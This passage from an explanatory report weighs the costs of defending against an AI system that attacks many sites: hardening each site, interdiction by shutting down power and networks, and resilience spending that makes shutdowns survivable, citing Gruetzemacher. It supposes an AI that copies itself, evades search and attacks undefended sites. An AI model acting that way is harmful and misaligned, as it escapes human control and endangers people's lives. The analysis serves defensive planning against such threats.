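| Interdiction alone | 700 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Both | 566 | 3,803 | 1,061 |

Hardening alone is cheapest when there are few sites or when better tools make hardening cheap. Combining hardening with interdiction is cheapest for 1,000 sites at the original price. Interdiction alone is never cheapest here, because the tenth of attacks that still get through would do too much damage at undefended sites.

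Adding interdiction is worthwhile if it costs less than achieving the same cut in successful attacks by hardening every site. At the original price of hardening, this holds above about 217 sites. The benefit also depends on how many copies the search misses. If interdiction only halves the number of attacks on 1,000 sites, using both costs 5,412, only slightly less than hardening alone.

The cost of interdiction includes the harm it does. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down power and networks could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and recommends such measures only when the AI would otherwise cause damage on a similar scale. In the example with 1,000 sites, interdiction is worth adding only if its total cost is below about 2,300. If the necessary shutdowns would cost 3,000, the defender should rely on hardening alone.

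Resilience can change that decision. Suppose spending 500 on food reserves, medical supplies and backup power reduces the cost of the shutdowns from 3,000 to 1,000. Interdiction then costs 1,500 in total and is worth using. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would also be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people could survive it, which would make the threat of one more credible to an AI system considering an attack.
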